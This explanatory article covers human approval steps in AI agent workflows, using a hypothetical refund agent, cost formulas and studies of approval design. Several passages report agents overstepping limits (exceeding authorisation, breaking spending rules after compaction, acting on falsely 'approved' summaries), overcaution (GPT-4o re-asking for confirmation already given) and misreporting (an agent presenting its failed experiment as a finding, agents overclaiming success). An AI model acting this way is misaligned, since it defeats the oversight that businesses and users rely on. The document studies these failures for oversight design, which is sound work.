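# Human approval in AI agent workflows: when to keep it, when to remove it, and how agents learn from it

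## Agents, workflows and human checkpoints

Human approval in AI agent workflows means that a person must allow an AI system's action before it takes effect. Companies use it where software built on a language model sends messages to customers, pays out money or edits business records. It resembles older office controls, such as the second signature on a large cheque, except that a program prepares the actions to be approved, and can prepare thousands in a day. Approval protects a business while nobody knows how reliable the software is, but for as long as it lasts, it takes up staff time and makes customers wait. Companies therefore have to decide which actions need approval at the start and when that approval can stop.

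### Agents, tool calls and workflows

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text. The model can write "I have refunded your order", but it needs a tool to issue the refund. A tool is an ordinary software function that developers connect to the model, such as one that looks up an order, issues a refund or sends an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, separates tools that fetch information from tools that change something. The distinction matters because a mistaken refund costs money, while a mistaken lookup usually just wastes a moment.

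A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions. Developers tell the model in advance each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* includes a tool named "cancel_order", which takes a customer's order number and cancels the order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* explains that when the model selects a tool, its output includes a structured block that names the tool and fills in those details. Separate software then reads the block and runs the function, so a company can have a person review the request before the function runs.

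Agents make tool calls in a loop. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model calls the order lookup, and the software returns the date and price. The model then searches the refund policy, calls the refund tool with an amount, receives confirmation of the payment, writes to the customer and stops. The model uses each result to choose its next call, so nobody has to set the order of steps beforehand. Developers do set limits on the loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build the software around a model, describes caps on the number of steps, the cost and the running time. Without such caps, a loop can run indefinitely.

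"Workflow" has two meanings in this field. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which programmers fix the path in code, and contrasts these with agents, where the model directs its own steps. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, regardless of who or what chooses them. The broader meaning suits a business better, because a refund passes through the same stages whether a clerk, a script or an agent handles it, and a manager wants to know at which stage a person should review it. "Agent" has no settled definition either. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

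Companies turn to agents largely for work that fixed rules handle badly. OpenAI's guide compares a traditional fraud system, which follows a checklist, with an agent that weighs context and can flag a suspicious payment that breaks no rule. The guide also lists refund approval among the tasks that require judgement and exceptions. Refunds are a good test of human approval because the actions are simple, the sums are easy to count, and the right answer often depends on things the policy leaves out.

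### A refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer has an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a week and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. Sometimes it pays people who are owed nothing, and sometimes it refuses customers with a good claim, who then shop elsewhere. The average error costs the retailer $200, so the agent's mistakes cost $4,000 a week if nobody intervenes. A person paid $30 an hour takes four minutes to review a decision, so each review costs $2 and reviewing every decision costs $2,000 a week.

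On these figures, full review is worth paying for, though not by a wide margin. A reviewer who stopped all 20 errors would save the retailer $4,000 at a cost of $2,000, while one who stopped only ten would save just enough to cover that cost. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, therefore has to exceed 50% for the prevented losses to outweigh the cost of review. The agent's error rate matters just as much. If it fell from 2% to 1%, even a perfect reviewer would only break even. These figures leave out the time customers spend waiting for an answer and the false blocks, which are correct actions that a reviewer stops.

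### Before, during and after the action

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person can examine the agent's work and change what happens next. The timing of the checkpoint determines what the person can still change.

An approval step comes before the action. The agent prepares an $80 refund, and the software holds the tool call until a person, the reviewer, allows it. In OpenAI's documentation, the whole run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. Only an approval step can entirely prevent the loss from a single bad refund, but every refund it covers has to wait for a reviewer, including the 98% that were right.

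In monitoring, the agent works without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt it. A supervisor at the retailer might see fifteen refunds go to one address in ten minutes and halt the agent, which prevents further refunds but doesn't undo the first fifteen. Monitoring suits long tasks, where a person has time to notice a wrong turn, and does little for an action that finishes in a second. Programmers work this way with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users are more likely to approve each action, while experienced users are more likely to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Monitoring also requires someone to pay attention, and some products enforce this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has a "watch mode" that requires active human supervision on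 sensitive sites such as email.

In an audit, a person checks actions after the agent has completed them, usually a random share known as an audit sample. If the retailer audits 50 of the week's 1,000 decisions, it spends $100 and finds about one error on average. The audit cannot stop a mistaken refund, but the retailer may recover the money or apologise to the customer, and it may change the agent's instructions before the same mistake recurs. Because the sample is random, the retailer can also use it to estimate the agent's error rate across all its work, though 50 cases give only a rough estimate.

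Other authors classify human oversight slightly differently. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists approval "in the loop", monitoring "on the loop" and review in batches, and adds oversight assisted by other AI systems. Zhou and colleagues list approval before execution, review after it, and escalation, which means sending a case to a person when a rule or an estimate of risk requires it. Escalation determines which cases reach a person, not when the person reviews them, so it can be combined with either approval beforehand or review afterwards.

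A human check is an approval step if it happens before the action has its effect outside the system. For example, a clerk who reads an agent's email before it is sent is working at an approval step, even though the agent has finished drafting.

One agent can work under all of these arrangements at once. Zhou and colleagues describe autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool. The retailer might let its agent look up orders freely, pay refunds under $50 subject to a weekly audit, and hold larger refunds for approval. "Refunds under $50" is then an action class, a group of similar actions that share one approval rule. According to Amazon's guidance for AWS customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without bounds.

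### Stopping errors and teaching the agent

Human checkpoints stop wrong actions and produce corrections (rejections, edits or explanations that show what the agent should have done). OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent grows. It also describes human intervention as especially important early in a deployment, because it exposes failures and unusual cases that developers can use to improve the agent.

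A company can easily use human review to block mistakes without learning from them. Suppose a reviewer clicks "reject" on an $80 refund and gives no reason. The retailer keeps its money, but nobody can tell whether the amount was too high, the item was ineligible or the customer looked dishonest. If the reviewer instead changes $80 to $68 and adds "we don't refund delivery on late returns", the retailer has a rule it can apply to later cases. An audit comes too late to save the money, but it can still produce the same note.

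Stopping errors also takes more review than learning from them. When nobody knows which actions are wrong, a person has to check all of them to stop the errors, but a sample can be enough for learning. A random check of 100 refunds a week costs the retailer $200 and finds about two errors, a tenth of what full review could find. If the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, though, a few examples may be enough to identify it. A company that removes an approval step can therefore still collect corrections if it keeps reviewing some of the work.

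Agents very often learn a domain norm from corrections: a standard that people in a business apply, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, suppose a retailer's policy allows returns within 30 days. When a customer who has ordered for eight years writes on day 33, experienced staff readily give the refund. They would refuse the same request from a month-old account with four late returns. An agent that follows the written policy refuses both customers, while an agent with a general instruction to be generous may refund both.

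Another agent might send payment reminders when an invoice is two weeks overdue. The accounts team may hold a reminder back if the client has an open complaint about that invoice, because demanding payment then could lose the client. Software teams have similar norms. Anthropic notes that automated tests can check whether an agent's code works, but human review remains crucial for judging whether it fits the wider system's requirements.

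New employees learn unwritten norms by watching colleagues and by getting them wrong once. An agent starts with whatever its developers put in its instructions, which OpenAI advises them to build from existing procedures, support scripts and policy documents. This is sensible advice, but it passes on only the norms that somebody has already recorded. The others tend to emerge when a reviewer rejects a proposed action that follows the written policy exactly.

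Managers sometimes call the use of such feedback "reinforcement", meaning any feedback that changes later behaviour. A supervisor may add a sentence about long-standing customers to the agent's instructions. Software may store the corrected case and show it to the model when a similar request arrives. Engineers may also train the model itself on the reviewers' decisions. Reinforcement learning is one form of that training. The model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A retailer can reinforce its agent's behaviour without reinforcement learning, for example by editing the instructions, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

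The distinction matters in practice because reinforcement learning needs a score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that programming and mathematics are natural targets for it because a computer can easily verify a correct answer. When a computer can't check the answer, such as whether an eight-year customer deserved three days' grace, the closest substitute is the judgement of the people who run the business, which they record at checkpoints.

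### Why removal is now a practical question

By late 2026 agents can do a large part of routine office work. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes updating customer records and filling in online forms as ordinary uses of its model, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that public models' abilities on technical work are also becoming harder to measure. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Its estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, as Anthropic noted in February 2026. Anthropic also found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had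 more than doubled since late 2025.

Agents perform worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its tests useful, although newer models had moved from clearly below the group's bar to borderline above it within a year. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own working week and graded them as it would grade staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% in October. In a further test of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, none met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

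The retailer can't decide from these scores alone whether to stop reviewing refunds. A model that succeeds half the time on a long programming task may handle 98% or 99.5% of short refund requests correctly, or it may fail on the exceptions that matter most to the business. But the scores do show that agents are now good enough for human review to be a large part of the cost of using them. If the retailer's volume rose to 10,000 requests a week, the agent could probably absorb the increase, while full review would cost $20,000 a week and need ten times as many reviewers. Longer chains of actions make full review even harder, and Bengio and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every step. Even so, Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that 73% of tool calls through its public programming interface had a human in the loop in some way.

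Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers decide when to relax approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. The refund agent's performance record starts with the 1,000 actions it proposed in the first week of review and the reviewer's verdict on each.

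## How an approval step works

Suppose the refund agent proposes to refund $80 for the broken kettle, and the retailer requires approval for refunds of $50 or more. The software stores the tool call, stops the run and notifies a reviewer. Most of the difficulty comes from the wait that follows, which may last ten seconds or a long weekend. During that time, a server can restart, the reviewer can go on holiday, or a colleague can refund the customer another way.

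### Pausing and resuming a run

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a function called "interrupt" that creates such a pause. LangChain, the company behind it, describes the steps in its documentation. A developer places the function in the code just before the refund. When the program reaches it, LangGraph saves the state of the run, including the results of earlier steps, under an identifier. The application shows the proposal to the reviewer, and the run waits. Once the reviewer answers, the application calls LangGraph again with the same identifier. LangGraph loads the saved state and passes the answer to the code, which then pays the refund or doesn't. OpenAI's toolkit works similarly, and an application can store a paused run and continue it days later.

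LangChain also supplies a ready-made version for tool calls, with four possible answers: approve, edit, reject and respond. "Approve" runs the call as proposed, while "edit" changes the details first, such as lowering the refund from $80 to $68. "Reject" blocks the call and returns the reviewer's reason to the model, so a reviewer who wants to see a photo of the kettle can reject the refund and tell the agent to ask for one. "Respond" is meant for tools that put a question to a person, and the model treats the reply as the tool's successful result. LangChain therefore warns against using it to refuse an action. An agent that receives "no, this was a final sale" as the result of a successful refund may well tell the customer that the money is on its way.

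The pause can depend on a condition, so that refunds under $50, for example, run immediately. The software checks the condition again when the run resumes, and if it is no longer true, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. A condition based on the refund amount is safe because the amount doesn't change, but one such as "the agent has refunded more than $1,000 today" is dangerous. It could be true at 11 p.m. and false the next morning, after the daily total resets, and the refund would then go through despite the reviewer's rejection.

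### The reviewer and the evidence

Someone has to choose the reviewer. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes an example email agent with settings for who approves, what they decide, when the agent pauses and which channel carries the request. In the paper's sample log, the person who started the task approves the email once the agent has written it. That suits an assistant working for one employee, but the retailer can't reasonably let customers who request refunds approve them.

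AWS describes a workflow for separate reviewers that issues a token, a code identifying the paused step, and then stops. An approval application shows the case to the reviewer and returns the token with the decision. AWS advises developers to save the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, before notifying anyone. It also advises them to highlight the most important facts. For the kettle, these facts might be the photo, the order date, the relevant line of the policy and the customer's earlier refunds.

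This information can change decisions considerably. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional approval prompt and 29 of 120 (24.2%) with the fullest evidence, organised for them. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts rather than listing them chronologically made a difference of about eight percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Participants with the fullest evidence also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% against 91.7%), so better evidence may come with a few more false blocks.

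### Why an instruction to ask first is weaker

Writing "ask before refunding $50 or more" in the agent's instructions is not enough on its own, because the refund tool would still work whenever the model failed to ask. Agents' judgement about their own authority is too unreliable to depend on. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of assigned tasks, at similar rates whether or not the action caused direct harm.

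*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested two ways to block an agent's hazardous actions, an instruction to pause and software that intercepts tool calls. It used 144 simulated tasks from personnel administration and IT operations. In 120 of them, the agent should have stopped because it lacked a necessary detail, a confirmed fact or permission. In the other 24, it had everything it needed. Across seven models, the instruction blocked between 63% and 83% of the hazardous actions, while the software blocked between 87.5% and 91%.

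The instruction also made some models far too cautious. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks with no safety instruction, one with the instruction, and 22 with the software check. With the instruction, it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Other models did better with the instruction, and GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more authorised tasks with it than without it. A company can't know how the instruction will affect its own model without testing it. In the experiment, a second model acted as the reviewer and judged whether the user had given permission. The results therefore support withholding the action in software, but they don't show how well a human reviewer would have decided.

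Instructions can also disappear during long tasks. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a $100 spending limit. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was visible, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs, because the summaries often kept the task and dropped the rule. (An agent that deleted emails from its user's inbox in early 2026 had also been told to confirm first.) Compaction weakened compliance with company rules much more than with general prohibitions, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow anyway. Chen found no such effect when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software preserves. Putting rules there is an easy improvement,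 but compliance still depends on the model.

An agent's summaries can even describe an action as approved when it is not. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small open models on new synthetic tasks and found false statements of approval in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval. The summary still described the change as conditionally approved, and the agent made it in two of four reruns. Replacing such sentences with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48. These errors are rare, and larger models may make fewer of them, but an agent's own notes are still a poor place to keep approvals.

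*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design that constrains applications without relying on any agent's self-restraint. For a refund, the payment tool must not run until it receives a valid approval. The agent must also have no other way to send the money. If its program can read the password for the payment system, it can call that system directly and bypass the reviewer. Instructions are still useful alongside the enforced step because they can tell the agent what evidence to gather before it proposes a refund.

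### Tying approval to the exact action

An enforced step can still let the wrong action through. Suppose a reviewer, Alice, approves the $80 refund. The agent then reads another message from the customer and raises the amount to $180. If the system recorded only that Alice approved a refund for this order, it may pay the larger sum.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would stop this payment. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the irreversible action, so the agent can request a payment but can't make one. The software writes each decision to a ledger, a record that it can add to but never alter. It also stores the evidence Alice saw and a hash of the action she approved with the decision. A hash is a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters even one digit.

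Before it pays, the adapter checks four things:

1. The run passed through the approval step that the policy requires for that route. A workflow with several branches may contain one that goes around the reviewer.
2. The decision belongs to the version of the policy, and the state of the ledger, that the software fixed when this transaction began.
3. The action about to run matches the hash of the approved one. If Alice changed $80 to $68, the ledger holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the $68 refund can run.
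4. Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic rule that replaced the reviewer, met its own conditions. Reuse requires the same policy, a matching case and an earlier reviewer whose authority is still sufficient.

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the payment. A change from $80 to $180 would fail the third check and need a new decision.

The experiments show that the bookkeeping can work. In one, the checker correctly sorted all 999 synthetic workflow plans, some of which had a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. Another replayed 271,035 public records of human decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions, and the recomputed hash matched wherever a record included the content itself. The experiments didn't run the design in a working business, compare it with an existing approval system or test whether an agent could get around the adapter. The design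 also can't establish whether Alice's decision was right, so all four checks can pass even if she approves a refund that the customer doesn't deserve.

The replay also showed that extending an approval beyond the case a person reviewed can be risky. In the translation records, reusing decisions on identical passages would have avoided 16.8% of reviews. Adding a rule that let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review would have avoided another 8.2%, but in roughly 63% of those extra cases the outcome differed from the recorded human decision. Some of those differences may have been matters of taste, but the rule was plainly too broad, and the ledger made it possible to trace the differences to that rule.

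AWS gives similar advice about standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that fit it run without a new decision. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it revocable. An approval for refunds of up to $60 on one faulty kettle model could meet that standard, but an approval for all refunds would remove human oversight of refunds entirely.

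### Plans, single actions and drafts

Approval systems differ in what the reviewer approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes between approval of an action, a plan and a set of changes to a file, among other things.

With plan approval, the agent might propose to check the order, refund the price of the kettle and send an apology. The reviewer makes one decision and can see what the agent is trying to achieve. But the agent writes the plan before looking anything up. If the order record then shows that the shop has already sent a replacement, the approved plan still includes a refund that the shop shouldn't pay. "Refund the price" also doesn't specify an amount, so a hash of the plan can't tie the approval to the exact refund.

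Approving each action solves those problems because the reviewer sees the final amount and the latest evidence. But it interrupts the reviewer more often and shows them the work in fragments. Four $45 refunds on one order may each look reasonable, or fall below the approval limit, even though the total is far too high. LangChain's default mode helps a little by grouping all the calls the model proposes in one turn into a single approval request. For new agents, however, LangChain now recommends a separate pause for each call, so that one action can proceed while another waits. For longer tasks, a sensible compromise is to approve the plan first, then require approval for any action that is irreversible or departs from the plan.

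The agent can also prepare a draft that a person sends. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a published workflow that sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves suggested replies as drafts. It notes that this preserves human control, while letting the agent send its own email does not. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that before agents, the person who approved a change to shared code typically also held the credential that carried it out. A draft restores that technical link between approval and action, because the employee reads the text and sends that same text from their own account.

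Email drafts give much of the protection of Guarded Commits without special software, as long as the agent has no permission to send. However, a person has to send every message, even routine ones. A draft can also sit unsent for days while the customer waits, and the agent may not know whether anyone sent it.

### Absent reviewers and repeated actions

LangGraph's interrupt waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a time limit. AWS lists omitting this limit as a common mistake, because work stalls when reviewers are unavailable. Cloudflare's example workflow for expense claims waits for up to seven days. When time runs out, AWS recommends passing the request to another reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe option, typically blocking the action. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises developers to block an action if the review times out. Tang and colleagues describe a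 published workflow that has separate branches for approved, rejected and timed-out requests, and sends the timed-out ones to a manager.

Holding a refund until someone approves it protects the retailer's money, but to the customer, no answer feels like a refusal. The retailer would probably do better to send the request to a second person after a few hours. In other cases, waiting is more dangerous than acting without approval. If an agent proposes to freeze an account that a thief seems to be using, and nobody reviews the proposal over a weekend, the losses could be large.

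An approval can also arrive too late to be valid. LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policy again after a long pause, before the action runs. If a colleague refunds the kettle by telephone on Saturday and the reviewer approves the agent's request on Monday, the customer gets two refunds unless the software checks the order again. The hash can't detect this problem because the proposed action still matches the one the reviewer approved.

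Restarts can also cause double payments. When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the step that contained the pause, so any code in that step before the pause runs again. If the step first emails the customer to say that a refund is under review, the customer receives the email twice. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the pause or in a separate step. Even then, a program can pay twice if it crashes after making a payment but before recording it, and then retries.

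The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. The software attaches a unique key to the payment request, and the payment system ignores a second request with the same key. In Guarded Commits, the adapter derives this key from the approval record, so retries of one approved refund should produce only one payment. This requires a payment system that supports such keys.

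The reviewer's screen can also cause duplicate actions. In LangChain's newer mode, if a reviewer answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the other actions may run while the screen still lists them as pending. If the reviewer answers them again, they run twice. LangChain advises developers to check the answers before sending them together, or to send them one at a time.

### The record of each decision

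AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the notification and the response. The retailer can use these times to see how long customers wait and whether reviewers respond faster than they could plausibly read. It should also record whether the payment went through, since an approved refund can still fail at the bank.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a log should record more than the fact that Alice approved something. It should also include the evidence as she saw it and the version of the software that displayed it. If a customer later disputes the refund, the retailer can then establish whether Alice overlooked the earlier replacement or was never shown it. They also suggest storing each proposal with the reviewer's edit so that the retailer can look for recurring corrections.

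### How common human steps are in published workflows

Few published automations include an approval step. Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 public templates that use a language model, all from n8n, a platform on which people build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. In the files that define the templates, they traced each path from a model for up to six blocks to see whether it reached an external action, such as sending an email, and what came in between. They counted a human step only on strong evidence, such as an approval block or the words "wait for approval". They classified a template as having a human step if at least one of its paths had one.

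| Between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic logic or checks, no human step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A human step on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Many of these templates had no external action to approve. The researchers found a path from the model to an external action in 4,268 templates, and only 167 of those, about 4%, had a human step. They checked 200 templates by hand and found that their method had classified the paths correctly.

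The figures describe published designs, many of which are probably examples or tutorials. Companies may add approval steps when they adapt a template, and the method could miss people who work outside the automated workflow, such as an employee who sends the drafts it saves. These limits may partly explain why the figures differ from Anthropic's estimate that humans were involved in 73% of tool calls, which was based on actual use and counted much looser forms of involvement. Even so, a company that starts from a public template will probably have to build the approval step itself.

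## Which actions need approval, and why most do at first

An approval step is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it causes. The refund agent's reviewer costs $2 for every decision but saves money only when they catch a mistake. A company can make this comparison for each kind of action its agent takes. The main reason to review nearly everything at first is that the company doesn't yet know all the numbers it needs for the comparison.

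### The value of reviewing one action

Suppose nobody reviews the action. The agent gets it wrong with probability p, in which case the company loses L. Otherwise, the company gains B. On average, the company ends up with (1 − p)·B − p·L.

A reviewer stops a wrong action with probability d, the catch rate. A caught error still causes a loss R, such as the work of preparing the refund again, while a missed one causes the full loss L. The reviewer also blocks correct actions at a rate f, and each false block forfeits B. Every review subtracts c for staff time and w for delay, whatever the verdict. With review, the average result becomes (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·[d·R + (1 − d)·L] − c − w.

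Subtracting the result without review from the result with it leaves the net value of reviewing the action:

V = p·d·(L − R) − c − w − (1 − p)·f·B

The first term is the loss that review prevents, and the remaining terms are the losses it causes. If V is positive, the approval step is worth having.

For the refund agent, p is 2%, L is $200 and c is $2. Assume the reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions, and set R, w and f to zero, which means that a caught error costs nothing, waiting costs nothing and the reviewer never blocks a correct decision. Review then saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $200 = $2.40 per decision and costs $2, so V is $0.40 per decision, or $400 over the week's 1,000 decisions.

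Forty cents is a thin margin, and modest changes to the assumptions remove it. The retailer would lose 20 cents per review at the 45% catch rate that the earlier experiment on approval prompts found for a conventional prompt, and gain about a dollar at the 76% it found for the fullest evidence. The estimate also sets some costs to zero. If a caught error instead leaves $10 of work, each delay costs 25 cents, and the reviewer blocks 1% of correct decisions at a cost of $30 each, V falls from plus 40 cents to minus 26. Full review of the average refund may therefore gain or lose a little money, so the retailer needs to know which refunds, and which other actions, differ from the average.

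### Reversibility, size and harm to other people

The loss L varies far more between actions than anything else in the formula. An agent might be ten times as likely to get one task wrong as another, but mispricing everything in the shop can cost a thousand times as much as putting a wrong note on one customer's record.

L depends partly on whether the company can undo an action and how soon someone notices the mistake. A clerk can correct a wrong delivery address in a minute before the van leaves, but after that the company loses the parcel. An action is therefore reversible only if someone is likely to find the error in time to reverse it. If nobody checks the records, a wrong edit may remain for years even though a clerk could undo it in seconds.

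Size matters because one average can cover two very different groups of requests. Suppose half of the retailer's requests are for less than $50, with an average loss of $40 per error, and the other half are larger, with an average loss of $360. The overall average is still $200. At the same error rate and catch rate, reviewing a small request loses $1.52 and reviewing a large one gains $2.32. If the retailer splits the requests into two action classes and reviews only the 500 large ones, it gains $1,160 a week, nearly three times the $400 it gains from reviewing everything.

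Some losses fall on people outside the company and never appear in its books. Suppose the agent closes customers' accounts when it suspects fraud, and is wrong 1% of the time. A mistaken closure might cost the retailer $20 in lost business and the customer $400 in store credit and wasted hours. Review appears to lose $1.88 per case if the retailer counts only its own loss, but gains 52 cents if it also counts the customer's. The retailer should count both, since the customer had no say in how much checking the agent received. The law may also require a person's involvement in some decisions, whatever the value of V.

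The table applies the same calculation to eight hypothetical action classes, assuming a catch rate of 60% and setting R, w and f to zero.

| Action class | Error rate | Loss per error | Cost of review | V | Arrangement these figures support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Look up an order | 2% | $1 | $2 | −$1.99 | Runs freely |
| Edit a note on a customer's record | 2% | $15 | $2 | −$1.82 | Audit sample |
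| Decide a refund under $50 | 2% | $40 | $2 | −$1.52 | Audit sample |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | 1% | $420 | $2 | +$0.52 | Approval |
| Reply to a written complaint | 3% | $150 | $2 | +$0.70 | Approval, as a draft |
| Decide a refund of $50 or more | 2% | $360 | $2 | +$2.32 | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1% | $5,000 | $10 | +$20.00 | Approval |
| Change prices across the whole shop | 1% | $20,000 | $20 | +$100.00 | Approval |

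The decisions in the bottom two rows are easy. Even if the agent were ten times as reliable at changing bank details, a $10 review would cost only $7 more than it saved on average, and a cautious company might well pay that to avoid a rare $5,000 loss. In the middle rows, small errors in the estimates could change the decision.

A working system at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, requires approval at roughly the points this reasoning would suggest. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform that builds and maintains recommender models, the programs that decide which products to show to which customers. It ran for 78 days across three lines of business. In one of them, the agent works through seven phases to produce a list of customers for a marketing campaign. In a normal run it stops only once, for an operator to choose the minimum score a customer needs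 to get onto the list. A lower minimum makes the list longer but includes less promising customers. Elsewhere, when model training fails, the agent reads the logs, diagnoses the fault and proposes new settings. Training doesn't restart until an operator approves the proposal or supplies other settings. Restarting uses computing equipment and data shared with other teams, so a bad fix can harm people who had nothing to do with the request.

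### Escalation by confidence

Cases within one action class also differ in risk, and a company may want a person to see only the doubtful ones. It can ask the agent, or a separate model that checks the agent's work, to estimate how likely each proposed action is to be right. The software then sends any case whose estimate is below a threshold to a person and lets the others run.

The value formula supplies the threshold. Solving it for p shows that review pays when

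p > (c + w + f·B) / (d·(L − R) + f·B)

With R, w and f at zero, the right-hand side is c / (d·L). For refunds of $50 or more, that is $2 / (0.60 × $360), or 0.9%, so a person should review every case where the agent is less than about 99.1% confident. For refunds under $50, the figure is 8.3%, so the agent can go ahead alone at 92% confidence. A single 95% threshold for all refunds would be stricter than necessary for small refunds and much too lax for large ones.

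The rule works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that actions an agent rates as 99% likely to be right are right 99% of the time. Suppose the refund agent reports 85% confidence in 100 of its weekly decisions and 99.5% in the other 900. If those figures are accurate, about 15 of its 20 errors are among the 100 doubtful cases. Reviewing those cases costs $200 and saves $1,800 by stopping nine errors. The net gain of $1,600 is four times the gain from reviewing everything.

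If the agent's confidence figures carry no information, the errors are spread evenly, with two among the 100 doubtful cases and 18 among the 900 confident ones. The reviewer still costs $200 but now prevents only about $240 of losses, and errors costing $3,600 go through unreviewed. If the agent is too confident across the board, the retailer can measure the excess by comparing the figures with reviewers' verdicts, then move the threshold to correct for it. Moving the threshold doesn't help if the agent is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

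Domain norms tend to produce this kind of error. An agent that refuses an eight-year customer on day 33 has correctly applied the written 30-day limit. Nothing in its instructions gives it reason to doubt the refusal, so it is confident even though it lacks the information that would show the refusal is a mistake.

Tests on longer work also give little reason to trust agents' opinions of their own output. In one trial by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the agents claimed more success than they had.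 Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. These tests didn't cover numerical confidence in short, routine decisions, where calibration may be much better, but they suggest that a company should measure calibration before relying on it.

A separate model that scores risk may do no better on hard cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a combination of fixed rules and a language model score 125 actions by a coding agent from 0 to 100 for risk. The study then looked for the cheapest threshold under unequal costs:

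| What the action deserved | Cost of letting it run | Cost of sending it to a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| To run freely | 0 | 1 |
| A person's approval | 5 | 0 |
| To be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost every action to a person. The system had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid letting any dangerous ones through. A stronger scoring model could safely release only a small fraction of the actions. Turan chose both the difficult actions and the 50-to-1 ratio, and a milder ratio would have let more actions run. Ordinary refunds would surely be easier to sort, but a company most wants a reliable score for the hard cases.

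Turan's study also suggests that what counts as a correct score depends on the reviewer. Three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one considered 87 safe to run, and the cautious one only 45. Human colleagues may disagree more or less than that, but where they disagree, a company has to decide whose judgement counts before it can calibrate an agent.

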